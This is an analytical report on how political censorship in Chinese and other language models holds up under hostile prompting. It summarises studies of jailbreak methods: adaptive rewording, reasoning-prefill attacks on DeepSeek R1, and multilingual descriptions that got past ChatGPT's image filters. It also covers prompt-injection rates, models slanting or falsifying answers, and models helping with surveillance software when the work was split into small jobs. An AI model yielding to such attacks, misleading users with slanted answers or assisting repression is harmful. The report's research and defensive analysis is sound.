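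DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in a fairly small share of its answers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so these figures reflect training rather than the filters in DeepSeek's app.

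CAISI separately tested how well the models resist attack. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a test of prompt injection, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey planted instructions. The malicious requests concerned crimes such as phishing, so the 94 per cent figure does not measure how easily a jailbreak gets an honest answer about Tiananmen.

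Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to make a political point, announcing that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The timing of their publication may also have been political. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

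In December 2025, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its list of questions, so these scores can't be compared with September's. The gap between languages conflicts with the finding by Reporters Without Borders that language made no difference, but the two organisations tested different models, and Reporters Without Borders judged live chatbots by reading their answers.

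American government testing then moved away from politics. In April 2026, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used jailbreaks, but only on requests about cyberattacks and biology, and the jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. Later in July 2026, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.

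More recently, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, a private company that tests AI systems. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Most Chinese and American models gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for the Chinese models. Critical answers did not always require a jailbreak. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally made its answers less favourable to Beijing.

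Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, worked with two police and investigation bodies to test DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, and published its findings on 16 November 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that the bureau checked each app against 15 security indicators, including access to location and biometric data. Tongyi failed 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8.

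The political half of the inspection used ten further indicators, for which the press reports give examples but no counts. The apps described Taiwan as a province of China and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". The bureau classed both "Taiwan is not a country" and "Taiwan is currently governed by the Chinese central government" as slanted or false. The second statement is untrue, but the first is a claim about sovereignty, on which governments differ, so grouping them makes the test less informative. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the bureau also complained that the apps would readily write inflammatory or defamatory content. The newspaper reported that four days after the bureau's announcement, a deputy minister said government agencies could not use any Chinese AI apps.

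Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek and found that it left out key facts about Estonian security and added Chinese positions without being asked, according to an article by the researcher Sarah Cook for CEPA, a think tank. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded a study of Chinese models and of products that other companies had built on them. Models from all ten companies showed some trace of Chinese information controls, even where developers had retrained them. The study also reported successful jailbreaks, but these produced instructions for making weapons or drugs such as fentanyl.

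### Has a state done this in secret?

CAISI's jailbreak test meets all three conditions for adversarial prompting between states: a government body ran it, the model was foreign, and the prompts were built to overcome a restriction. It was a mild attack, since CAISI ran its own copy of a freely available model and published what it found. The Swedish study is a less clear case, because an agency can pay for research without directing it. Taiwan's inspection doesn't appear to qualify, since neither press report mentions a jailbreak.

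None of the attempts described here was a covert state operation to jailbreak a rival's censored chatbot, and the accounts contain no sign that a government was behind the hobbyists of January 2025. This is weak evidence that such operations don't happen, because an intelligence service that wanted an embarrassing answer from DeepSeek could have copied a trick from Reddit, and its prompt would have looked like everyone else's. It would also have gained little from secrecy while private users were publishing the same answers.

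### What a bypass changes inside China

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in her 2018 book *Censored*, argued that Chinese internet censorship works mostly through friction. The authorities make information take more time, money or effort to reach, and most people give up, although determined ones get through. On this account, censorship can succeed even when some people get around it, so a screenshot of DeepSeek discussing Tank Man does not show that it has failed.

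A bypass matters if it makes censorship easier for many people to evade. The spelling trick took only one extra sentence, but it spread on Reddit and X, which mainland users can't open without special software, and Hombert expected DeepSeek to fix it quickly. Anyone who wants to help Chinese users has to publicize a trick, but a well-known trick soon reaches the company's engineers, whom the national standard already requires to watch for adversarial input.

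Users also have to know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of the Jasic case won't look for a permitted way to phrase a question about it. Gazzetta points out that its testers had time to experiment, while a factory worker in the middle of a dispute doesn't. People with more education and free time will get more out of a censored chatbot, and they are also the most likely to have other ways around the censorship. Anyone with a suitable computer and some technical skill can run a model with open weights at home, without the company's filters, or download a version that someone has retrained to answer freely.

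Users in China also risk being identified. Hombert and the testers at Gazzetta could fail repeatedly without consequence, but a user in China leaves a record on a Chinese company's servers. Each reworded attempt is further evidence that the question was deliberate, and may count towards the suspension that the national standard prescribes for persistent users. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warns that the apps can identify their users and that Chinese law obliges the companies to hand data to the authorities. Gazzetta thinks that attempts to get round the restrictions could mark people for surveillance. Both have reasons to stress the danger, and neither names anyone whom the authorities punished for a prompt, so the size of the risk is unknown. Even so, the fear of being identified may stop people from trying.

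Roberts also argued that censorship can backfire when people notice it. DeepSeek's vanishing answers are easy to notice, and Gazzetta's testers used them as clues to what information the model had. The recent models that Ozerov tested mostly give full answers that support the official position, so users have no vanishing text to photograph and may not suspect that anything is missing.

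## How well do political restrictions hold up under hostile prompting?

Most of the political restrictions that researchers have attacked in controlled tests failed, though a few models resisted most attempts. The broadest test is *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a September 2026 study of ten models: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies, and two small open-weight models. The researchers first measured what the models refuse without an attack, then ran their attack on a separate set of requests. The attack results therefore don't show how easily the refusals in the first experiment would break.

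### What the models refuse without an attack

The first experiment used requests from an "ordinary citizen" on 18 policy topics, such as pension reform and voter identification. Some asked for help organising a peaceful, lawful action, such as a petition or a one-day strike, and others for help writing an essay or opinion piece alone. Half the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and the government. One request for a protest about press registration was set in Xi'an and Suzhou, then in Tokyo and Osaka, then in the invented towns of Oakridge and Pineville.

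In English, the four Chinese companies' models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of otherwise identical ones set in foreign democracies. They refused 28.5 per cent of those set in invented towns, so the mention of a place alone doesn't explain the higher rate for China. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined to help and pointed the user to officially approved channels.

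The same models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people and 32.6 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. The difference remained even when the requests supported the government, with the models refusing 53.7 per cent of those to organise people and 23.6 per cent of those to write in its favour. The study links this to earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. For non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

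These averages combine results that differed widely between companies. Doubao refused organising requests more often than opinion requests by 49 percentage points, Qwen by 42 and Kimi by 19, while DeepSeek showed no such gap. Doubao also refused 61.1 per cent of the requests set abroad, while the other three each refused about one in eight or fewer.

The Chinese models also refused 42 per cent of requests to write criticism that didn't try to organise anyone. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could apparently tell these requests from calls to mobilise people. When the researchers asked them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, they labelled 95.2 per cent of the opinion requests as not mobilising anyone. When asked to classify requests to organise political action in China, Doubao declined 61 of 72 times.

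American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, against 14 per cent for countries that don't. Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* gives an example from that study, in which Claude wrote a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump but declined to write one about China's leader or Thailand's king. American companies may have trained their models to avoid exposing users to prosecution, or the models may have absorbed the caution from their training text. Neither study establishes which explanation is correct, so a gap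 between countries does not by itself prove that a government ordered the restriction.

### Less open refusals in Chinese

The researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese companies' models. The models still refused requests involving organising about 30 percentage points more often, but the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18.

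Part of the explanation is that the models withheld help less openly in Chinese. Deflections made up 23.0 per cent of political answers in Chinese, against 2.2 per cent in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap between China and abroad to 32 points, still only about half the English figure. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the Chinese-language answers are.

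The study defines deflection inconsistently. The main text describes deflections as replies that send the user to official channels, hedge heavily or otherwise avoid helping. But the coding rules class a reply that only points to official channels as a refusal, and one that gives partial help as a deflection. Many of the 23.0 per cent classed as deflections were therefore probably partial answers that contained something useful.

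### How the attack test worked

The attack test used 144 requests in English, Chinese and French. Whenever a model refused one, a program reworded it and tried again, up to 64 times. The program drew on a library of known techniques: hypothetical framing, invented personas, asking for an outline or a translation instead of the thing itself, switching languages, and lightly disguised wording. It could combine several techniques, and it learned which ones worked on each model.

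Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10 by how well it satisfied the original request, and only a 10 counted as a success. The program therefore could not succeed by gradually changing the request to an easier one. The main result is the conditional attack success rate, the share of requests that a tested model first refused but fulfilled after hostile rewording.

To see why this differs from strictness, suppose that two models receive the same 100 requests:

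| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at first | 80 | 40 |
| Gives in under attack | 60 | 4 |
| Conditional attack success rate | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| Still withholds after the attack | 20 | 36 |

Model A looks twice as strict as model B before the attack, but B withholds almost twice as much as A afterwards. An auditor who sent each request once would have wrongly concluded that A was harder to misuse.

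A low conditional rate can also mislead. A model that refused only 10 of the 100 requests, then answered one of them under hostile prompting, would match B's 10 per cent but withhold only nine answers. The rate is also calculated from each model's own refusals. If one model refuses only the most blatant requests and another also refuses borderline ones, the attacker is trying to overturn different sets of refusals.

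### Which models held

In English, the program overcame 74.5 per cent of refusals by the Chinese companies' models and 40.7 per cent of those by the American companies' models. The table gives the rates for each model. Its second column comes from a separate part of the study, in which the researchers sent 58 similar requests in English without adversarial prompting.

| Model | Similar requests refused without attack (%) | Refusals overcome, English (%) | Chinese (%) | French (%) |
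|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9 | 8.3 | 31.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7 | 15.6 | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9 | 67.6 | 38.5 | 50.7 |
| Doubao | 96.6 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 79.3 | 87.5 | 57.6 | 26.6 |

Of the four models in the American average, two mostly kept refusing and two mostly complied. In English, GPT-4o complied more often than every Chinese model except DeepSeek. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how well its refusals hold up.

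The language of the prompts made a large difference, but the effect varied by model. The program overcame 87.5 per cent of DeepSeek's refusals in English but only 26.6 per cent in French. It overcame Claude's refusals at nearly four times the rate in Chinese as in English. An attacker who speaks several languages, or has a translation program, can choose the language in which a model's restrictions are weakest.

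The study found that strictness and robustness were "essentially unrelated" across models, though with so few models it could easily have missed a moderate link in either direction. The results do show that a model that refuses often is not necessarily hard to break. Doubao and Kimi refused more than 90 per cent of the 58 similar requests, yet the program overcame about 70 per cent of their English refusals in the attack test.

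According to the study, only Claude and Gemini were both strict and robust. This is clear for Claude. Gemini was clearly robust, but whether it was strict depends on the measure, since it openly refused only 20.7 per cent of the 58 similar requests. In the attack test, the researchers measured strictness by whether the judge model considered a request fulfilled, so a model could look strict by giving partial or evasive answers without refusing.

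The researchers call the attack results preliminary, and AI models scored the replies. A curious person would probably give up well before the limit of 64 attempts, so a restriction that only makes answers harder to get can succeed even if a program beats it. An intelligence service could run thousands of attempts and develop unpublished techniques, so for such an attacker the figures are closer to a minimum, provided that the scoring was correct.

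### What the 144 requests asked for

The requests behind the 74.5 per cent figure were mostly about subjects other than Chinese censorship, so the figure does not measure how much of that censorship an attacker can undo. The study describes a core of 96 requests for help with authoritarian acts, with twelve each on election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, ethnic persecution, mass surveillance, suppression of the opposition, personality cults and the erosion of democracy.

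The researchers adapted these requests from a test by Hall in *The Dictatorship Eval*. One of Hall's scenarios is a request for a system that uses facial recognition to identify protest organisers. Another is a request for a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would rise when people shared official content and fall when they joined a protest without permission.

A Chinese model that refuses to help design a censorship office is refusing to assist with harm, much as an American model would, not protecting the Chinese government's account of history. The attack therefore measures how easily someone could get a model's help with repression. This matters in competition between states because a government could use a rival's model to build its own surveillance system. The attack doesn't measure whether a user can find out what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

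The researchers didn't attack the refusals from their first experiment either, so their results don't show how quickly, if at all, the same program could get a model to help with a petition in Wuhan after it had refused.

Hall's own results are a reason for caution about Claude's score. In March 2026 he tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent of them. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine programming work on software whose code made its authoritarian purpose plain, and all five models complied almost every time. Claude, for example, added logging to a program designed to give worse answers to people it identified as critics of a company.

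These programming jobs asked for less than the direct requests did. Adding a log to someone else's system is a smaller task than designing the system, so the models didn't necessarily do anything they had refused before. But a state that wanted help with surveillance software could divide the work into jobs like these. A model that resists one library of reworded requests may have little protection against this approach.

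Future scores for Claude on these requests will be harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Free Systems, the newsletter in which Hall publishes, reported that the company was using his test to train and evaluate its models. A good score may partly reflect training on the test. Hall wants further scenarios to stay secret for this reason.

### Can an attacker recover censored history?

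In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring access to censored information. They collected questions on 96 sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that American models treated as harmful. They asked DeepSeek's R1 the rest and kept the 10,030 it censored.

R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of these questions and gave stock answers favourable to China to the other 97.3 per cent, so this is mainly a test of reframing. In both cases R1 skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers. The attack exploited this by adding the opening of a typical piece of reasoning to the prompt, several times if necessary. R1 then usually carried on reasoning and answered the question. The method worked on 97.86 per cent of the questions.

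This result comes from a copy of R1 run outside DeepSeek's service, where the company's filters could not remove the answers. Naseh and colleagues found that official web chatbots censored many prompts that the local models answered. The difference was especially large for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally. The 97.86 per cent figure therefore describes what people with the model files and suitable computers can do, a group that includes any state but few ordinary users.

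An answer also counted as recovered, whether or not it was accurate, if R1 reasoned and then gave something other than a refusal or a stock reply. To check accuracy, the researchers compared R1's jailbroken answers to a sample of 600 questions with those of R1-1776, a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. One AI judge preferred the jailbroken answers 58 per cent of the time and another 62.5 per cent. These preferences don't establish accuracy, because both answers to a question could be wrong.

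R1 processed some sensitive material without a jailbreak. The researchers took 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, translated them into English, and asked R1 to summarise them or translate them into another language, which it did with no sign of censorship. Direct questions seem to trigger the restriction more than the subject itself does. This is of limited use to someone looking for forbidden information, because they would already need to have the article, but it would help someone who wanted to condense or translate such material for others.

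In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu show that an attack on refusals alone would miss inaccurate answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, without trying to overcome any restriction. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time. GPT-4o never refused, and the models from outside China gave completely inaccurate answers 6 to 10 per cent of the time.

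One Chinese model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An attack success rate calculated only over prompts that a model initially refused would leave this answer out, because the model replied.

### An attack that often backfired

Hostile prompting can also make a model refuse more. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tested seven models on 3,600 political prompts, first plainly and then inside an invented scenario in which kittens would suffer if the model didn't comply. This is a jailbreak because the user supplies the text, though the paper calls it prompt injection.

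Complete refusals rose in four of the seven models. The refusal rate went from 39 to 66 per cent in Qwen 2.5, from 37 to 63 in GPT-4o and from 20 to 30 in Mixtral, and rose by less than two points in a DeepSeek model. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful because the published shares for that model add up to only 92 per cent and two of them are identical to Qwen's.

Refusals fell in the other three models. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 63 to 30 per cent, but the attacker gained little because 88 per cent of the model's replies under attack were irrelevant or nonsensical. The attack worked more clearly on OLMo, where refusals fell from 21 to 7 per cent, and on Llama 3.3, where they fell from 32 to 22 per cent.

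These results are compatible with the much higher success rates elsewhere. The kitten scenario was a single fixed trick, and companies may well have trained their models to recognise this kind of emotional blackmail. A program that tries dozens of approaches can drop tricks that make a model more likely to refuse and keep those that work.

Some of the refusals attributed to Chinese censorship may have been ordinary safety refusals. Half of the prompts were based on questions about Chinese politics that Promptfoo had put to DeepSeek. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 per cent of Promptfoo's questions, many of which asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting.

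### Political images

OpenAI's image generator has a different kind of political restriction, meant to prevent fake pictures of real politicians in inflammatory scenes. In *PC²*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 requests for such pictures, involving 36 public figures. Some requests paired a politician with a symbol, such as a Nazi flag, and others included a slogan, such as "Crimea is Ukraine" written on a page. ChatGPT's filters blocked all 240.

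The researchers then replaced names and symbols with descriptions and wrote the parts of each request in different languages. They chose languages from places with little connection to the dispute, expecting this to make the combined meaning harder for a filter to detect. The attack succeeded on 86 per cent of the requests when GPT-4o handled the conversation, 68 per cent with GPT-5 and 76 per cent with GPT-5.1. With randomly chosen languages, the rates were only 25 to 32 per cent, so the choice of languages mattered.

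People judged these results, which makes them more convincing than scores from an AI model. An image counted as a success only if the politician was recognisable and the political meaning remained. Sometimes ChatGPT offered several interpretations instead of an image, and the researchers had to tell it to go ahead with one.

Choi and colleagues also tested a defence. Translating requests into one relevant language before filtering them still let 14 to 18 per cent through. Adding a program that inspected the finished picture cut the highest attack success rate from 86 to 11 per cent. On its own, the inspection program missed 108 of 207 offending pictures.

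Governments have ties to some of this research. The image study's lead author works at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, a state body, and the study targeted models from OpenAI, an American company. DARPA, the American military's research agency, partly funded the work on R1, a Chinese model. Both teams published their methods, and the Korean team reported the weakness to OpenAI. Employment or a grant doesn't show that a government directed the attack, so neither case clearly counts as state action. But both governments have easy access to people who know how to carry out such attacks.

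### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

The tests differ too much to rank the restrictions by their headline figures. The reported break rates are 98 per cent for Chinese censorship of history, up to 86 per cent for OpenAI's image rules, and 74.5 per cent for Chinese models' refusals to help with repression.

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Starting point | Attack | Measure of success |
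|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* | Mainly help with authoritarian acts | Whichever of 144 requests each model refused | Up to 64 adaptive rewordings | Complete help, scored by AI |
| Naseh and colleagues | Answers on subjects sensitive in China | 10,030 questions chosen because R1 censored them | Starting the model's reasoning for it | Any reasoned answer that was not a refusal or stock reply |
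| *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* | Answers to sensitive prompts about several countries | All 3,600 prompts, refused or not | One fixed scenario | Change in the refusal rate |
| Choi and colleagues | Inflammatory pictures of real politicians | 240 requests, all blocked | Descriptions in several languages | A recognisable picture with its meaning intact, judged by people |

The two success rates use different measures, and that alone could explain their order or even reverse it. The rewording program's 74.5 per cent counts only replies with a perfect score, and would have been higher if any reply that wasn't a refusal had counted. R1's 97.86 per cent would have been lower, perhaps by a lot, if only complete and accurate answers had counted.

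The attacks also had different advantages. The attack on R1 exploited a quirk of that one model and faced no company filter. The image attack had to get past live filters, but its designers adjusted it to each version of ChatGPT. The rewording program had to use one library of techniques on eight very different models. The kitten scenario result is a change in the overall refusal rate, not the share of refused questions that were answered once the scenario was added. If the scenario had turned 500 refusals into answers and 500 answers into refusals, the overall rate would not have changed.

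Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Claude and Kimi faced the same requests, program and limit on attempts, so the difference between 8.3 and 73.6 per cent probably reflects a difference between the models. To find out whether censored history is easier to extract than help with surveillance, researchers would need to run the same attacker against both kinds of request on the same models. They would also need to test both the companies' live services and downloaded copies, because a restriction that fails on a downloaded copy may still hold in the app that most people use.

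## Can political restrictions be made harder to break, and at what cost?

The main ways a developer can make a political restriction harder to break are to train the model on attacks, filter its answers as well as the questions, keep restricted information out of the training data, and have the model give a slanted answer instead of refusing. Slanted answers give an attacker the least to exploit, and users are also the least likely to notice them. None of these methods does much to stop someone who can download and retrain the model.

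### Training, filtering and removing knowledge

To train against attacks, a developer collects prompts that got past the model's refusals, pairs each with the reply the model should have given, and trains the model on the pairs. This works best against attacks that resemble the ones collected.

The Chinese technology company Huawei worked with Zhejiang University to train a version of DeepSeek's R1 with stronger content restrictions, using 1,000 of Huawei's own chips. According to Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, Huawei said the model blocked nearly 100 per cent of political and other forbidden content in ordinary use, but 40 per cent when users disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. These figures combine politics with toxic speech and incitement to crime, so they don't show how well the political limits alone held.

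Huawei put the loss of performance at under 1 per cent. Xie reports in *STAR-1* that general safety training on only 1,000 examples improved reasoning models' safety scores by 40 per cent on average, also with a marginal loss of ability. But such measurements can miss an increase in refusals of harmless questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* argues that a company that is liable for forbidden answers, but not for needless refusals, will find it cheaper to restrict too much. China limits this somewhat by requiring that a model refuse at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions.

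A filter on answers can catch forbidden text however the user worded the question, although disguised spelling may still get past it. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) rate filters and standing instructions as the easiest controls to change but also the most superficial, because they don't remove any of the model's knowledge. Filters also make users wait if they check the whole answer before showing it. If they instead check the text as it appears, users see answers vanish, as they did in DeepSeek's app.

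Removing knowledge from the training data is the most thorough restriction because it leaves nothing for a jailbreak to recover, although a user can still paste in an article on the subject. Ball and Hackemann rate this as the most expensive method, since the developer must retrain the model from scratch. It could even make censorship harder, because a model trained without any account of a massacre can't recognise a veiled reference to it. Users would find it hard to tell whether information had been removed deliberately or was simply missing from the training data.

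Alibaba does not seem to have removed knowledge of the best-known censored subjects from its models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) questioned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 12 censored topics, including the Tiananmen protests and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, so they still had at least some knowledge of these topics.

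### From refusal to reframing

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that can describe pictures. They collected 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Of these, 155 showed something with a record of censorship or suppression. The other 45, such as the standard portrait of Mao, were political but officially acceptable.

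Seven Chinese and two Western models described every image three times in Chinese and three times in English. The researchers also asked the models about 52 of the subjects by name, without a picture, and showed them altered versions of 14 famous images. This produced 21,708 answers.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each checked every answer for refusal and, separately, for reframing. An answer counted as reframing if it favoured the official account over the documented facts, for instance by calling a detention camp a vocational training centre. The table shows how Claude classified answers from four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

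| Model | Released | Refusals (%) | Reframed answers (%) | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

Most of the 28-point rise in reframing must have come from cases that the oldest model answered without a slant. That model refused 9.0 per cent of the time, so even if every refusal had turned into a slanted answer, this would account for less than a third of the rise. Yang and colleagues' description of the change as censorship migrating from refusal to reframing therefore fits only part of it.

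The newer models also write about four times as much, so a judge has more text in which to find a slanted phrase, and they may recognise more of the people and events in the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the models' size and architecture also changed, and that the trend, across only four versions, is not statistically significant. Their results don't show that Alibaba chose reframing as a defence against jailbreaks.

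The slant seems to be related to political sensitivity. The Chinese models reframed 18.4 per cent of their answers about the sensitive images and 3.5 per cent of those about the acceptable ones. For the Western models, the figures were 5.9 and 0.4 per cent. Every model reframed more often in Chinese than in English. The overall difference between Chinese and Western models is less certain. The Chinese rate was 3.2 times the Western one when Claude judged the answers, but only 1.6 times when GPT-5.5 did, and with nine models the difference was not statistically significant.

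The true rates may be higher than the table shows. In a sample of 200 answers, Claude identified only 44 per cent of those that at least two of three human experts classed as reframing. The experts also often disagreed with one another, so the boundaries of the category are unclear.

A keyword detector caught 73 per cent of the refusals but only 4.6 per cent of the reframed answers. An alert reader might catch more of the reframed answers, because the slant is not always subtle. The share of reframed answers that openly endorsed the official position rose from 47 per cent in the oldest Qwen version to 75 per cent in the newest.

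### Attacking a model that already answers

Suppose a dam has collapsed and killed hundreds of people, and a journalist asks two chatbots about it. One refuses to discuss it. The other replies that engineers drained the reservoir safely and nobody was hurt. She can tell from the refusal that the first chatbot is withholding something, and she can reword her question until it answers. The second chatbot's reply gives her no reason to try again unless she suspects it is false.

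Automated attacks have a similar problem. A program that rewords a request whenever a model refuses will stop at the first fluent answer, even if it is false. The program would need a reliable account of the facts to check the answer, and someone who already had that account might not need the chatbot.

Removing refusals also leaves in place any false answers the model learned separately. Casademunt and colleagues expected that disabling refusals would remove most of the censorship on questions the Qwen models always refused, so they preferred questions that the models sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully. On their 90 test questions, several methods got more of the truth from the models, but none eliminated the false answers.

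Reframing can still fail if it leaves a recognisable trace. Naseh and colleagues could attack R1's stock answers because these lacked the model's usual written reasoning. They acknowledge that the attack may not work on models that hide their reasoning. Hiding it would also prevent comparisons like the one Qiu and colleagues made between R1's reasoning and its answers. But users would lose a way to check, on every subject, how a model reached its conclusions.

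Casademunt and colleagues also found that censored models, when asked, could judge whether their own replies were true nearly as well as an uncensored model. An auditor could use this to flag suspicious answers with little effort, but would still have to find the correct information.

### Open weights and the retrained R1

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can train the political restrictions out of their copies. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this with R1 in early 2025. It identified about 300 censored topics, retrained the model using 40,000 prompts in several languages, and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity's accompanying page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reports no loss of mathematical or reasoning ability.

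Later tests showed that the retraining had largely worked but had left two problems, the first of which was inaccuracy. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 censored questions to R1 1776 and got no refusals or stock replies. But its answers were not always accurate, as the AI judges' preference for the jailbroken original had suggested. One answer wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy that he had signed but not written. Retraining may have taught the model to sound critical without making it more accurate, though one example is weak evidence for that.

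Naseh and colleagues also tested for bias by comparing both sets of answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The jailbroken R1's answers were closer to o3-mini-high's about 70 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of which model was more neutral, because o3-mini-high has restrictions of its own.

The other problem was that the censorship could return when the model was compressed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in two forms, one with full numerical precision and one with each of the model's numbers rounded to save memory. The compressed version refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system, but the full version answered questions on all ten.

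Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model during development but ran a compressed one in its live service, where the researchers saw similar censorship. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. Retraining may have suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, so that rounding the model's weights to compress it brought some of that behaviour back.

*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's own version of R1. The company trained it on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and another 110,000 that taught it to refuse harmful or unsuitable requests. In Microsoft's tests, it answered 99.3 per cent of previously blocked prompts, against 99.1 per cent for R1 1776, and produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 1776 or the original. Asked about the pros and cons of population control, the original praised Chinese policy,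 while Microsoft's version listed arguments on both sides. Microsoft's version also refused to explain how to steal a car, which the original had done in general terms.

A developer can therefore remove political restrictions from a model while strengthening its restrictions on crime. But retraining a model of R1's size is expensive and has to be repeated for each new release. Retrained copies also fall out of use. According to the *Microsoft AI* page on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, no provider there had offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. The original developer of an open-weight model has no lasting control over determined users with money, but most people will keep using the version in the official app.

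### Do safety methods also serve censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They point out that alignment methods work regardless of whose values they serve. A developer can use the same training to make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or the history of a protest. Researchers who make refusals more resistant to jailbreaks therefore help anyone who wants a model to refuse certain requests, including censors.

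Ball and Hackemann argue that this is already happening. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also cite Musk's changes to Grok as an example of a company owner using the same controls.

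They think the danger is growing because more people get their information from AI and only a few companies supply the leading models. A company that wants to sell in a large censored market might apply that market's rules to all its users, since separate versions cost more.

Huawei's hardened R1 supports Ball and Hackemann's main claim, since one project covered both political content and incitement to crime. There is weaker evidence that alignment research has made censorship more effective. Several of their examples involve keyword lists or edited standing instructions, which require little research. They also acknowledge the objection that governments have other tools and can ban a foreign model.

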